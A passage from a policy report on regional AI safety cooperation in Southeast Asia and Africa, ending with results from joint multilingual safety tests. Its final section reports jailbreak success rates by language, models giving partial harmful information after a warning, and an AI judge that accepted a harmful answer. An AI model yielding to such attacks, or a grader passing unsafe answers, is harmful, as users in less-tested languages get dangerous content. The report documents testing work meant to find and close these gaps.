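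Timor-Leste joined ASEAN at the summit that adopted the declaration. Digital Policy Alert's *ASEAN Member States adopted Declaration on Establishment of ASEAN AI Safety Network* names only the other ten countries as implementers, perhaps just because of the timing. It would be a pity if the omission were deliberate, since a new member with a very small civil service has more to gain from shared specialists than almost anyone.

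### What the network would do

CADE describes the network's main functions as sharing knowledge, coordinating research, bringing disciplines together and supporting national and regional safeguards. The governments mention misinformation, fraud, cross-border harms and the uneven technical capacity of their countries. They also want civil society groups, universities and companies to take part.

Most of the functions that CADE describes are capacity building. They do not include a list of national contact points or a procedure for incident reports, so the network would have to take on the relay role later, if its members want it.

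The network would also have a fairly junior place in ASEAN. It supports the Working Group on AI Governance and the Digital Senior Officials' Meeting, the civil servants who prepare the digital ministers' decisions. In ASEAN's *2026 Hanoi Digital Declaration* (2026), the ministers gave the working group the lead on AI safety and described AI SAFE as one of the "supporting mechanisms".

A proposal for a joint demand to an AI developer would therefore probably go to the working group, then the senior officials, then the ministers. Urgent warnings would need a shorter route.

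The leaders left funding and working arrangements to the digital ministers and asked Malaysia to return with a formal proposal. Malaysia wants to host a permanent secretariat, which would need funding every year for an office and staff.

ASEAN's members already pay equal shares of the budget of its main secretariat in Jakarta. If AI SAFE cost $2.2 million a year, to take an illustrative figure, an equal share would be $200,000. That would be a much heavier burden for Timor-Leste than for Singapore, whose economy is more than 200 times the size. Malaysia could pay most of the bill as host, though its neighbours might then see the network as a Malaysian project. Outside partners could also pay, but they would have their own ideas about what to teach and test. It might be most realistic to fund the office through small membership fees and particular projects with partners' money.

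### The delayed launch

In August 2025 ASEAN's secretary-general, Kao Kim Hourn, looked forward to the network's formal establishment "by early 2026", according to Malay Mail's *Asean set to adopt AI safety network at 47th summit in 2026* (2025). By December the forecast was only for some time in 2026, according to the US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected to Launch in 2026* (2025).

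The digital ministers met in Hanoi in January 2026 and endorsed the leaders' declaration. Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, announced that the secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur, as The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* (2026) reports. The ministers' declaration from that meeting contains no budget, staffing plan or opening date.

At the Cebu summit in May, the leaders' paragraphs on digital policy and AI covered small firms, cybersecurity and shared computing, but not AI SAFE. On 18 July, Kao told officials in Shanghai that the network would be "formally established within this year" (Kao, 2026, *Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance*).

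The leaders met again in Manila from 15 to 17 November. Kao told reporters the next day that the leaders and their partners had adopted or noted 117 documents, according to VietnamPlus' *49th ASEAN Summit highlights action-oriented regional cooperation* (2026). The outlet's account of the results does not mention AI SAFE. The leaders also adopted a declaration on AI, mainly about helping small firms use the technology. On governance, it encourages members to strengthen voluntary frameworks under their own laws, as Asianet Newsable's *ASEAN Leaders Back New AI Declaration to Boost MSME Digital Growth* reports.

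ASEAN could still meet Kao's deadline, because a few weeks of 2026 remain. If it does not, the digital ministers' next meeting would be a natural occasion for the launch. They met in January in both 2025 and 2026.

The voluntary design explains only part of the delay. The global Network is also voluntary, yet it held its first meeting six months after the Seoul statement, without a secretariat or a budget. Several of its members already had institutes whose staff could start talking to each other, while most ASEAN governments have no such team. Malaysia also planned a permanent office from the beginning, which takes longer to set up than a series of meetings.

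Each of ASEAN's eleven governments could have named one official in January 2026 without waiting for the office, and these officials could have held a monthly call while the ministers settled the funding. The governments could still do this.

### Other ASEAN bodies that could help

ASEAN launched a regional computer emergency response team (CERT) in Singapore in October 2024 to help its members share information about cyberattacks. In May 2026, 19 months later, ASEAN's leaders were still welcoming progress in making the team operational. AI SAFE may need at least as long after its launch to become useful.

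If the CERT works well, AI SAFE could send it reports of AI-assisted hacking and avoid building a second system for the same officials. The CERT would be a poor fit for other harms. For example, if a chatbot recommended ten times the right dose of a drug, a cybersecurity officer might reasonably ignore the report because it doesn't involve an attack on a network.

The region also has its first shared high-performance computing facility, which is open to every member and has a capacity of 4.2 petaflops, or 4.2 million billion calculations a second. If this refers to high-precision arithmetic, as the ratings of scientific computers usually do, it equals about 60 of Nvidia's H100 chips. That is tiny compared with the data centres that train frontier models, but it would be enough to run many open-weight models through tests in Khmer or Burmese. The leaders mentioned research in AI, data analysis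 and scientific simulation as uses, but not safety testing, so AI SAFE would have to ask for time on the facility.

### The national institutes in Singapore and Malaysia

Singapore has the region's most experienced institute. Its staff helped lead the Network's first joint tests, so they know how the methods developed and which parts caused trouble. A newcomer cannot easily learn this from the published guidance.

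Malaysia's institute is much newer. *Govt Launches AI Malaysia Berhad To Lead National AI Strategy, Replacing NAIO* describes plans for it to test systems, train people, share knowledge, arrange technology transfer and help write standards, drawing on experts from government, industry and universities. The government also launched AI Malaysia Berhad, a central AI agency under the Ministry of Digital, and gave it the role of national AI "security" institute. Their similar names could confuse a foreign laboratory that wants to report a problem, so Malaysia would do well to publish one contact address for both.

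Having a national institute and the regional secretariat in the same country has practical advantages. The secretariat could borrow testers from the institute until it has its own, and the institute could try out training courses on Malaysian officials before offering them to the region. The other members could limit Malaysia's influence as host by sending their own staff to Kuala Lumpur and choosing the network's director from a different country.

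Some neighbours have useful experience but no comparable institute. Vietnam has passed an AI law and issued a decree on how to enforce it. Thailand has set up a centre for AI governance practice and is building a Thai language model. Officials in Laos or Timor-Leste may learn more about writing rules with a small staff from these countries than from Singapore.

A practical case shows why a regional office might be worth having. In January 2026 Cambodia and Japan agreed to cooperate on a large language model for Khmer, as The Nation's *Japan backs ASEAN's needs-driven AI development initiative* (2026) reports. Suppose Cambodia's health ministry later wants to know whether the model gives safe advice to pregnant women. It could:

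- ask Singapore's institute which test method to use
- ask Malaysia's institute to look for ways around the model's safeguards
- apply for time on the shared computers
- pay Khmer-speaking midwives to write questions and check the answers

Only the last step has to happen in Cambodia. At present the ministry would have to find out who can help with the other steps and make three separate requests. AI SAFE could make those requests for the ministry, and then offer the method to Laos or Myanmar for tests in their own languages.

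### Could Singapore connect ASEAN to the global Network?

Singapore takes part in both groups, so it is the obvious link between them. But ASEAN has not publicly asked it to represent the region in the Network, and AI SAFE's functions do not include such a role.

An informal relay would be easy to start. When the Network publishes new guidance, Singapore's institute could write a short note on what it means for a team of three people, and AI SAFE could translate it. Before each Network meeting, the institute could ask its neighbours which failures they have seen in their own languages, and report back afterwards. None of this would require changing the Network's membership.

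Confidential test results would be harder to pass on, because the other Network members might object. Some neighbours might also hesitate to send Singapore reports that embarrass them.

Singapore took over the ASEAN chair from the Philippines in November and will hold it through 2027. Its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, chose "deeper integration, wider partnerships" as the theme. As chair, Singapore could put the relay and Wong's pilot for incident reporting on ASEAN's agenda. The work could stop when another country takes the chair, as may have happened to AI SAFE after Malaysia's year. A written arrangement between Singapore's institute and the secretariat in Kuala Lumpur would be more likely to last.

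Japan, South Korea and Australia also belong to the Network and hold regular talks with ASEAN, so Singapore is not the only member that could pass on the Network's guidance. If Singapore and Malaysia found it hard to agree on who does what, Japan could pass it on with less local rivalry.

### Japan's support

Japan has gone furthest in supporting AI SAFE by name. Its digital minister and those of ASEAN adopted the *ASEAN–Japan Digital Ministers' Joint Statement* (2026) on safe AI in Hanoi on 15 January 2026. They pledged to cooperate through both the Working Group on AI Governance and AI SAFE.

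The ministers also mentioned two programmes. The ASEAN AI Safety Network Partnership Programme focuses on capacity building, and the ASEAN Programme on AI Governance and Safety Testing is part of their work with the working group on tests and evaluation methods. AI SAFE thus had a partnership programme before it had a working secretariat, which may help, because the first courses could begin under the working group and move to the secretariat later.

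Another task is to compare ASEAN's guide on generative AI with the Hiroshima Process code of conduct, a voluntary code for AI developers that came out of Japan's G7 presidency in 2023. Officials would record which commitments match. A company that already follows the Hiroshima code could then see what else ASEAN expects of it.

Yoshimasa Hayashi, the Japanese minister who proposed the statement, said many countries at the meeting had stressed the need for AI that reflects their languages and cultures, and for a foundation that avoids "excessive reliance on foreign systems". Japan aims to meet these needs by developing models with each country, as it plans to do with Cambodia. This still involves a foreign partner, and Cambodia would be more independent if its own engineers could test and update the Khmer model after the Japanese team left.

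At the Manila summit on 17 November, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, announced a Japan–ASEAN AI Safety and Security Partnership to address new risks from the rapid development of AI, according to Daily Tribune's *Japan pledges stronger ASEAN ties on security, trade, AI* (2026). The partnership is too recent to judge, but it moves AI safety from digital ministers to heads of government, who can release money more easily.

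### China's offer

All eleven ASEAN members sent representatives to a ministerial roundtable with China in Nanning on 17 September 2026. They discussed common rules on the ethics and safety of AI, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam seeks to build safe AI future with China, ASEAN* (2026). Vietnam's deputy science minister, Hoang Minh, proposed joint research on testing and an exchange of methods for assessing risk. He also wanted tests to take account of language and culture, much as the ministers had in their statement with Japan.

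Wang Jingtao, deputy head of China's internet regulator, asked the participants to encourage open-source AI, narrow the digital divide, keep AI safe and controllable, and strengthen multilateral cooperation. The organisers unveiled a China–ASEAN AI academy and released an AI ethics and safety initiative for ASEAN, according to 中国侨网's *2026中国—东盟人工智能部长圆桌会议在南宁举行* (2026).

On 16 November, Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said China had agreed to transfer AI technology and provide more training to Malaysia and other ASEAN countries, according to El Balad. Earlier, in Shanghai, Kao had called for ASEAN and China to coordinate more closely on standards, capacity building and safety norms.

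### Working with competing partners

The members' foreign ties overlap, so the countries don't fall neatly into two camps. In July, Vietnam signed the agreement to establish the Chinese-backed World AI Cooperation Organization, but it also hosted the meeting that produced the statement with Japan. Singapore belongs to the Network and has a regular dialogue with China on digital policy. Malaysia wants Chinese technology and will host a network that Japan supports.

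The United States is also involved, though its main agreement with ASEAN in Manila concerned online scams. At the same summit, President Trump spoke of America's lead in what he calls super intelligence and said "we hope to keep it that way", according to Head Topics' *ASEAN adopts online scam principles, DEFA signed*. He gave little sign that the United States would share its technology, which may make the Chinese offer more attractive.

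This competition is mostly good for training in the region. An official from Laos can take a course on testing from Japan and another from China, and probably learn something from both.

Standards are harder to combine. China requires generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so a Chinese safety test may count some political answers as failures. A Japanese or Singaporean test might accept the same answers, or penalise a model for refusing to give them. If ASEAN adopted either test in full, it would also adopt a political judgement that some members reject.

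But much of the technical work does not raise this problem. No government wants a chatbot to help with bank fraud or recommend a fatal dose. AI SAFE could build a shared test from questions on topics like these, and each government could add its own questions on politics or religion and keep those results separate.

Taking the questions from several partners would also help with conflicts of interest, because countries that supply models to Southeast Asia may also supply the tests. Testers could then check whether a model does well only on questions from its own country.

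### Is a voluntary network enough?

Critics often say that ASEAN's consensus rule produces many documents and few results. AI SAFE partly supports this criticism. Almost two years after the digital ministers endorsed the project, it has a declaration, a host city and offers of help, but apparently no working office. Members broke no promises when the date slipped, because they had promised little. Kao himself said after the Manila summit that commitments need to become concrete and measurable actions.

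ASEAN can also make binding agreements when its members want them. Ministers signed the Digital Economy Framework Agreement on 14 November 2026, and it should take effect in early 2027, according to Xinhua's *49th ASEAN Summit kicks off in Philippines* (2026). Kao calls it legally binding and region-wide. It sets common rules on matters such as electronic payments, online shopping and data protection.

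The part on AI is much less binding. In SunStar's *Asean regional AI policy eyed amid digital economy pact signing* (2026), the Philippine trade official Allan Gepty says that ASEAN's agreements on AI usually concern economic and technical cooperation, such as training workers. The members will negotiate specific programmes once the agreement takes effect. They evidently found it easier to bind themselves on payments, where every country can expect more trade, than on AI, where they disagree about the risks and how to address them.

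Defenders of the voluntary approach argue that it keeps all eleven countries in the network. This argument is convincing but incomplete. Vietnam already has an AI law, while Malaysia is still preparing one. Myanmar is in a political crisis, and ASEAN is only considering whether to restore the full participation of its political representatives. A treaty that satisfied all of these governments would probably contain very little, and some of them might not ratify it. Complete membership also matters more for safety than for many other subjects, because criminals can move to whichever country is left out.

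However, AI SAFE is useful only if its members take part in its work. Voluntary rules suit training and shared tests, because taking part requires little and benefits every member. But a government whose officials profit from scam centres can join the network and never report a centre.

Binding rules might not solve this, because ASEAN has no equivalent of the European Commission to investigate a missing report. Accepting reports from banks, charities and researchers would help more, and the network has a reason to try it because the declaration welcomes civil society.

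The members also don't have to move at the same speed. The ASEAN Charter allows a smaller group to go ahead with an economic commitment if the others agree, an arrangement known as "ASEAN Minus X". AI SAFE is voluntary, so a few countries could probably start a project even less formally. For example, Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam could agree on common categories for AI incidents in 2027, test them for six months and let the others join when they're ready. If the categories work, the members could include them in the AI programmes they negotiate under the new digital agreement.

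## Africa: one member country, a research hub and plans for a continental body

Africa has more plans for regional AI safety work than institutions to carry them out. Kenya belongs to the Network, a university hub in Cape Town does research and teaching, and researchers have published two detailed proposals for a continental body. The African Union (AU) set itself safety goals in 2024. But as of early December 2026, no organisation was publicly known to test AI systems on behalf of the continent's governments.

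### Kenya's seat in the Network

Kenya's special envoy on technology, Philip Thigo, represented the country at the Network's launch, as Mabonga reports in *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya's Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch*. President William Ruto had appointed him in March 2024. The envoy's office is part of the Office of the President and the State Department for Foreign Affairs, as Opoku explains in *What Kenya gets right on AI governance*. Most other members take part through technical bodies, whereas a diplomatic office like Kenya's is well placed to negotiate but has to find people elsewhere to design and run tests.

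It is unclear whether Kenya has an AI safety institute. The Network's paper on testing agents, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), credits its section on Kiswahili (Swahili) to "Kenya AISI", but *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams et al., 2025) found no dedicated institute anywhere on the continent. "Kenya AISI" may just be a label for the officials and researchers who take part.

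Kenyan contributors wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing for the third joint testing exercise, as did only one other member outside the lead institutes. According to Adan and colleagues, the Kenyan contributors also built the tools that agents needed to attempt the ten tasks, translated the dataset into Kiswahili, annotated results and helped analyse records from the cybersecurity tests. The published paper names Kenyan staff as co-authors.

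Because Singapore's institute ran Kenya's tasks and led the analysis, Adan and colleagues rate Kenya's independence in the exercise as "minimal" and call the collaboration "extractive". That seems harsh given the credit Kenya received, but they have a practical point, as there is no evidence that Kenya could rerun its own ten tasks on a new model without asking another institute.

Kenya's work can still help its neighbours. Kiswahili is also an official language in Tanzania and Uganda, and many people speak it in Rwanda, Burundi and the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo. A good Kiswahili test of a banking assistant would be useful in all these countries.

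Kenya has no evident mandate to speak for other African countries. Opoku describes the envoy's job as representing Kenya, and the AU wants its own Commission to lead Africa's participation in global debates on AI governance. Kenya could still informally pass on news from Network meetings, as Singapore could in Southeast Asia.

Kenya is also making its own agreements. In September 2026, Thigo said Kenya was working on a declaration on AI safety cooperation with countries including Australia and the United Kingdom, according to Capital FM's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026). That month Kenya signed a declaration on responsible AI with Anthropic, days after the company had named Kenya in a report on the misuse of its models, according to Whitehead's *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic had removed an account that a single actor used to produce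 Kenyan political content at scale, according to Capital FM's *Africa is racing to write AI rules, but who are they for?*. Kenya holds a general election in 2027. Other African countries with upcoming elections would benefit from knowing what the account produced and how Anthropic found it, but no regional office is responsible for telling them.

### Is Africa excluded from the Network?

Kenya had been a member of the Network for six months when, in May 2025, Wiaterek and colleagues described "Africa's exclusion" from its discussions as a critical gap. The phrase is literally wrong, but their argument is mainly about access to information. They think countries need to take part in such forums to learn about risks that nobody will voluntarily tell them about. Kenya's membership does little for the other 54 AU members unless Kenya shares what it learns.

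Segun and colleagues are more precise, acknowledging that Kenya is a member but arguing that African perspectives have had little influence on the global debate. Joanna Wiaterek and Cecil Abungu, two of the three people who had written of exclusion, are among the paper's 25 authors, so the two accounts probably differ only in wording.

The complaint about influence is convincing, but the one about information is weaker because the Network publishes its guidance and its members don't automatically share confidential test results. For most African governments, the larger problem is that they have nobody to apply what is already public. Orembo similarly argues that Africa needs institutions that can produce their own evidence, because countries that cannot test imported systems have to rely on evidence from elsewhere.

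### The African Union's strategy

The AU's Executive Council adopted the African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) in July 2024. It is mostly about development, but it includes three plans for safety:

- a centre of excellence on AI safety and security, to analyse risks to digital systems, politics, democratic institutions and critical infrastructure
- an annual conference on AI safety and security
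- an expert group on how AI affects peace and security

The AU has since appointed the expert group, according to Segun and colleagues. The AU planned to designate its centres of excellence in 2025 and 2026, but in July 2026 Orembo was still arguing for a regional safety institute under the AU. The strategy's core projects do not start until 2028, after a review in 2027.

The strategy's definition of safe and secure AI is also rather narrow. It focuses on keeping out unauthorised users and on preventing and fixing data breaches, so it misses harmful advice from a system that nobody has hacked. Elsewhere the strategy mentions wider dangers, such as fraud, deepfakes and autonomous weapons, and a new centre would need to address these too.

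The African Union gives more practical reasons why Africans are missing from global meetings. Most meetings take place in rich countries, which are expensive to travel to, and African experts often don't hear about them in time. The Union proposes a website listing important events, and workshops to agree on common positions beforehand. Both would be cheap, and a regional contact point could start with them.

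### The first proposal: a working group, then a task force

Wiaterek and colleagues would build on a different organisation, the Africa AI Council. Smart Africa, an alliance of 40 African countries that promotes digital development, initiated the Council, and a summit in Kigali endorsed it in April 2025. Three organisations, including the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, agreed to help with its strategy and provide its secretariat. A month later, the Council had no public agenda. Its main purpose was economic, and the researchers expected it to avoid heavy regulation.

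Under the proposal, the Council would begin with a temporary working group of African experts, which it could convene immediately. The group would develop a common African position on AI risks, advise the Council and represent it at international meetings. It would be based at the Council but be independent enough to work with others.

The Council would then set up a permanent task force, with experts in AI and its social effects. The task force would check that AI systems in use meet its safety standards, and study how risks might affect particular countries. Governments often lack this kind of research when they write policies. The task force could build on existing groups such as the ILINA Program and the Wits MIND Institute.

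The argument for starting regionally is that a shared team could begin work sooner and protect countries while they develop their own institutions. Wiaterek and colleagues cite recommendations that allow 12 to 24 months or more to build AI governance in a single country. As national units mature, they would take over local testing, and the task force would become a forum where they compare methods.

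This last step follows the principle of subsidiarity, since countries take back the work once they can do it themselves. It could be hard to carry out, because organisations rarely give up staff and budgets willingly. Some small countries may also never have a national unit. The founding agreement could deal with both problems by requiring a review every few years and guaranteeing continued testing for countries without a unit.

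The proposal is less clear about enforcement, since only national law could stop a company from selling a chatbot that fails the task force's standards.

### The second proposal: a five-point plan

Segun and colleagues published a broader plan in August 2025. It calls for:

- AI policy based on human rights, with a focus on the people most vulnerable to harm
- an African AI Safety Institute
- public education about AI, through schools, online courses and media campaigns
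- an early warning system, with benchmarks in more than 25 African languages
- an annual AU forum on AI safety and security

The institute would test models developed in Africa, study risks and help governments respond to them. It could form local teams for particular problems, such as political disinformation, and would represent African priorities in international discussions. Segun and colleagues also want it to secure access to advanced computing to run automated evaluations of frontier models. They cite an estimate that Africa hosts less than 1% of the world's supercomputers.

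Computing may be less of an obstacle than this suggests. A tester in Accra can send questions to a commercial model over the internet and pay for each answer. The institute would need to own or rent chips mainly to test open-weight models. Zawya's *New frontier* reports that a new foundation in Kigali plans computing grants for 25,000 innovators, with initial funding from the African company Cassava Technologies. The institute could apply for similar support.

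The early warning system would monitor social media, messaging services and radio for deepfakes and coordinated disinformation, and alert journalists, community groups and authorities. It could help prevent violence, but it would also be a powerful surveillance tool. The same paper describes fears that governments in Zimbabwe and Uganda could misuse facial recognition. The plan's human rights principles partly address this risk, but they don't cover who would control the system or who could see private messages. Limiting the system to public posts would be a sensible start.

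The AU forum would have a mandate of at least ten years and bring together all 55 member states. It would publish an annual report on risks and incidents, draft model regulations and negotiate with technology companies for the whole continent. The negotiating role might be the most valuable, because a company would find it harder to ignore a request for access to a model from 55 countries together than from one small country.

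### How the two proposals compare

| | Wiaterek and colleagues | Segun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Host | The Africa AI Council for the working group; undecided for the task force | The AU Commission for the forum; undecided for the institute |
| Speed | Working group immediately, task force later | No start date; the forum would last at least ten years |
| Independence | Some freedom for the working group; the task force's autonomy is still to be decided | Undecided for the institute; the forum would answer to the AU Commission |
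| Cost | No budget; saves money by using existing experts and pooling resources | No budget; needs a well-funded institute, computing and a monitoring system |
| Main tasks | Common position, advice, safety standards and support for national units | Testing, research, public education, warnings and collective negotiation |

The difference between a working group and an institute matters most when a government needs a quick answer. If Malawi's health ministry wanted to know whether a new model gives safe advice in Chichewa, a working group could tell it within weeks which questions to ask the supplier, but would have no laboratory to test the model. The institute could run the test, but probably not for several years.

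The proposals are therefore more useful together. A working group could start in 2027, collect requests like Malawi's and use them to decide what kind of laboratory Africa needs. This would also avoid spending most of the first budget on equipment for tests that nobody had asked for.

Neither proposal has a budget. If a continental institute cost $10 million a year, about what many of the Network's members were spending in 2024, an equal share would be $250,000 for each of Smart Africa's 40 countries or about $182,000 for each of the AU's 55. Nigeria or Egypt could afford that, but it would be a lot for São Tomé and Príncipe, so basing contributions on national income would be fairer.

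### What the African Hub does

The closest thing to a continental body so far is the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, which opened in Cape Town a month after the five-point plan appeared. Several people worked on both. The plan's authors include Jonathan Shock, who speaks for the Hub, and Rachel Adams, who heads the Global Center on AI Governance, which co-founded the Hub. Adams was also a lead drafter of the AU strategy, according to AI4D's *Launch of the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security* (2025).

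The Hub has a three-year programme of research, training and policy work. ITWeb's *UCT opens African hub to lead AI safety debates* (2025) reports that the Hub's partners include Masakhane, which develops language technology for African languages, and Deep Learning Indaba, which brings together African machine-learning researchers.

The UCT AI Initiative's page for the Hub lists planned red-teaming workshops, quarterly hackathons, a course in AI diplomacy for policymakers and free online courses for partner laboratories across Africa. It also lists 20 student places: 15 for honours, four for master's and one for a doctorate. That is a good start for one university, but it is fewer than one student for every two African countries. The online courses and workshops will probably have more effect on the rest of the continent.

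The Hub also offers toolkits for governments, computing resources for researchers and platforms where communities can report harm. These platforms could become the first part of an African relay. If a woman in Lusaka reports a deepfake of herself, the Hub could check whether similar cases have appeared elsewhere and contact the company whose tool made it. The Hub would need an agreement with each government before passing on confidential reports from police or regulators.

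### New bodies in 2026 and the debate in Lomé

Eswatini has come closest to creating a new national institute. On 27 October 2026, its standards authority and the company AICE Africa launched an AI Safety and Standards Centre of Excellence. According to allAfrica's *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre*, the centre will first modernise the authority's operations, then train auditors and regulators and offer services to industry. A laboratory to test AI systems has only been proposed, and certification will depend on validated methods, qualified staff and accreditation.

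The centre plans to use two international standards, ISO/IEC 42001 on managing AI and ISO/IEC 23894 on AI risks. They can help check whether a bank has sensible procedures for its chatbot, but not whether the chatbot gives good answers in siSwati. According to The Standard's *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre*, the partners also plan shared test methods and a report on African AI standards. A summit is planned for July 2027. Many African countries have standards bodies, so they could copy this approach without creating a new agency.

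In Kenya, the Jomo Kenyatta University of Agriculture and Technology has a centre for AI capacity building across Africa. It became a founding member of a UN-supported training network in July 2026, according to the university. The centre could train officials from neighbouring countries, while Thigo's office handles the diplomacy.

Some people want a much stronger organisation. Former prime minister Lassina Zerbo told a peace and security forum in Lomé, Togo, that a single African body should set standards, coordinate technical help and act quickly when AI threatens security. TechTrendsKE's *There Is Momentum for an African AI Authority* suggests other functions, such as vetting high-risk systems and using emergency powers to coordinate responses to cross-border incidents.

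Such an authority would resemble the EU AI Office, and member states would first have to give it legal powers. TechTrendsKE doubts that one central body would work. A donor-funded network might produce good advice that nobody has to follow, while an AU institute could be too slow to keep up with the technology. TechTrendsKE prefers a small central office with regional centres for computing and data.

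That seems the best model for a continent this large. One centre could cover Kiswahili-speaking countries, using Kenya's tests from the Network, and another could start with French-speaking West Africa. The central office would then need only a few people to share methods and deal with global bodies.

### Dependence on foreign donors

Money for African AI safety work comes largely from abroad. Britain and Canada fund the Hub. Japan pays for a project on AI and cybersecurity governance for members of the AU's Peace and Security Council, according to allAfrica's *Kaiptc Launches Continental Ai Cyber Security Project*. The International Science Council (2026) reports that foreign grants and multinational companies provide most of the funding for AI research in Kenya.

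Donors can influence what researchers study without giving instructions. An employee of the Hub's Canadian funder also co-wrote the five-point plan. This shows how closely the funders are involved, though it doesn't discredit the plan.

Wiaterek and colleagues call for "sovereign" expertise to address the wider problem of dependence. They want African countries to keep cooperating with foreign partners and to join international projects on more equal terms. The African Union thinks African governments and companies should provide most of the continent's AI investment. Neither has secured regular funding for safety work.

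The more immediate danger is that the Hub's grants will run out. Its three-year programme is expected to end in autumn 2028, just as the AU's core projects are due to begin. If African governments paid for even a few permanent posts by then, the Hub could keep its most experienced people while it looked for new grants.

### Overlap between the African Union and Smart Africa

The AU and Smart Africa could easily duplicate each other's work. The AU plans a centre of excellence and common positions for global meetings, while the first proposal would give Smart Africa's Council a task force and a common position of its own. A developer that wanted to discuss a fault in its model might hear from the AU, Smart Africa, Kenya and the Hub.

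The AU includes every African country, so it has a better claim than Smart Africa to speak for the continent. Smart Africa is smaller and might move faster, but at least 15 AU members do not belong to it. Wiaterek and colleagues expect the Council to connect national and regional work, but don't explain how it would divide tasks with the AU. Segun and colleagues avoid part of this problem by placing their forum under the AU Commission.

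The AU could handle political positions while Smart Africa organises technical help, with a single contact point for both. They have worked together before, when Smart Africa contributed to the AU strategy. They should agree on this before any new office opens, because merging two offices later would be much harder.

The Standard's *Who gets a say as Africa races to write AI rules?* reports that a new Africa Public Interest AI Council, with six members and support from the Open Society Foundations, will advise governments for an initial two years. The council will not regulate or run AI projects, so it should not get in the way of a safety institute, but it will compete with one for the attention of the same officials.

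### More urgent needs

About 600 million Africans lack reliable electricity, according to TechTrendsKE, so a finance minister could reasonably ask why AI safety deserves any money. Wiaterek and colleagues accept that many governments treat it as a minor issue and give much higher priority to using AI for economic growth.

They reply that the benefits of AI depend on its safety, and that AI is already causing some harm, including through failures in African languages. Segun and colleagues add that governments and donors are already promoting AI to speed up development, so the safety work has to happen at the same time. If a ministry buys an AI system for its clinics, testing it first is part of spending that money well.

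The shortage of specialists is a stronger reason to hesitate than the budget. An institute with a budget of $10 million a year would cost the equivalent of less than two cents for each person in Africa without reliable power, but an engineer who tests chatbots can't also be fixing a hospital's computer system. A continental body would therefore do best to begin with AI that governments already use in health, banking and elections, where a failure would affect people soonest.

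Some extreme risks also need attention. At a webinar described in Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety*, Darlington Akogo of the company minoHealth AI explained how he had prompted an AI agent without safeguards to design toxic substances. He argued that governments should act before someone misuses such a system. An African institute could not prevent this misuse alone, but Akogo's work shows that researchers on the continent can already help study frontier risks.

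## What joint tests across countries and languages have found

The Network's three published joint testing exercises provide good evidence that people who know a language well can find failures that English-language tests and automatic graders miss. There is much less evidence on where those people need to work. Canada's institute reviewed answers in Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu, and Singapore's reviewed answers in Hindi, although each of these languages is spoken mainly elsewhere.

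| | First trial | Multilingual exercise | Exercise on AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| First results | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
| Members | The United States, Britain and Singapore ran the tests, with advice from others | All except the United States | All except the United States |
| Languages | 14 in one of the three tests | 10 | 9 |
| Models | Llama-3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | A larger closed model and a smaller open one, both unnamed |
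| Size | Three public question sets | 699 English prompts and more than 6,000 translated ones | 156 tasks in each language |
| Grading | Comparison with known answers | One AI judge, checked by people | Two AI judges, and people |
| Disagreement between people and AI judges | Not measured | Up to 18.9%, depending on the language | 15% to 41%, depending on the judge and the language |

All of these models are now old. Adan and colleagues had found no fourth published exercise by October 2026.

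### The first trial

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) called the trial a proof of concept. The three teams mainly wanted to know whether their results would match.

In a joint test on a set of school maths problems, Singapore's team first scored the model at 89.9% and the American team scored it at 96.4%. The teams shared their code and records, and found that they had allowed answers of different lengths and used different methods to pick out the final number. After they removed these differences, Singapore's figure rose to 96.2%.

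Scores on a reading test varied more, from 73.3 for the British team to 82.7 for the American team, which had put more work into its prompts. Two regional laboratories could easily report a gap this large between two equally good models, so they would need to share their code as well as their scores.

The American institute also ran a general knowledge test in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili. However, the worked examples in the prompts were all in English, which may have disadvantaged the other languages. Members concluded that native speakers could help make such tests fairer. Adan and colleagues found no documented African role in analysing the Yoruba and Swahili results. The trial measured knowledge, so it doesn't show whether Swahili speakers were more likely to get dangerous answers.

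### Safety in ten languages

The members then tested whether safeguards work in languages other than English. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes published a first summary in *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), and Vij, Chua and colleagues reported the full results in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026).

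The English prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into breaking its rules). Members translated them into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, although some languages had only part of the set. Singapore's institute ran the models in every language, and a third model graded the answers as acceptable or unacceptable. People fluent in each language then reviewed the answers, and their verdict overrode the third model's when the two differed.

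The reviewers accepted an average of 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Most languages were slightly behind English, and all were within about 10 to 15% of it. On privacy, though, both models did better in some other languages than in English.

Jailbreaking was the weakest category. Attacks on one model succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. Among 127 cases in which Korean and English produced different answers, the attack worked only in Korean in 98 and only in English in 29. Japanese and Korean have plenty of digital text, so the problem is not confined to low-resource languages.

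In Kiswahili, the two models' scores differed by up to 31 percentage points, depending on the category. For a Kenyan bank, the choice of model could therefore matter more than the general gap between Kiswahili and English.

The reviewers also found failures that the scores do not show. In several languages, the models began with a warning and then gave part of the harmful information anyway. In one Farsi answer, a model refused to reveal defence secrets but ended by recommending a messaging app popular with Farsi speakers for sharing such information. The AI judge accepted this answer. When a user asked about a neighbour who was making illegal guns, the advice in English was to avoid the neighbour and tell the authorities, but in Farsi it was to talk to the neighbour.

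Models often replied in the wrong language. One answered more than 75% of the Telugu prompts in English, so its Telugu score largely measured its English safeguards. Many other Telugu answers counted as harmless only because they were irrelevant to the question, though an irrelevant answer might still harm someone asking for medical advice.

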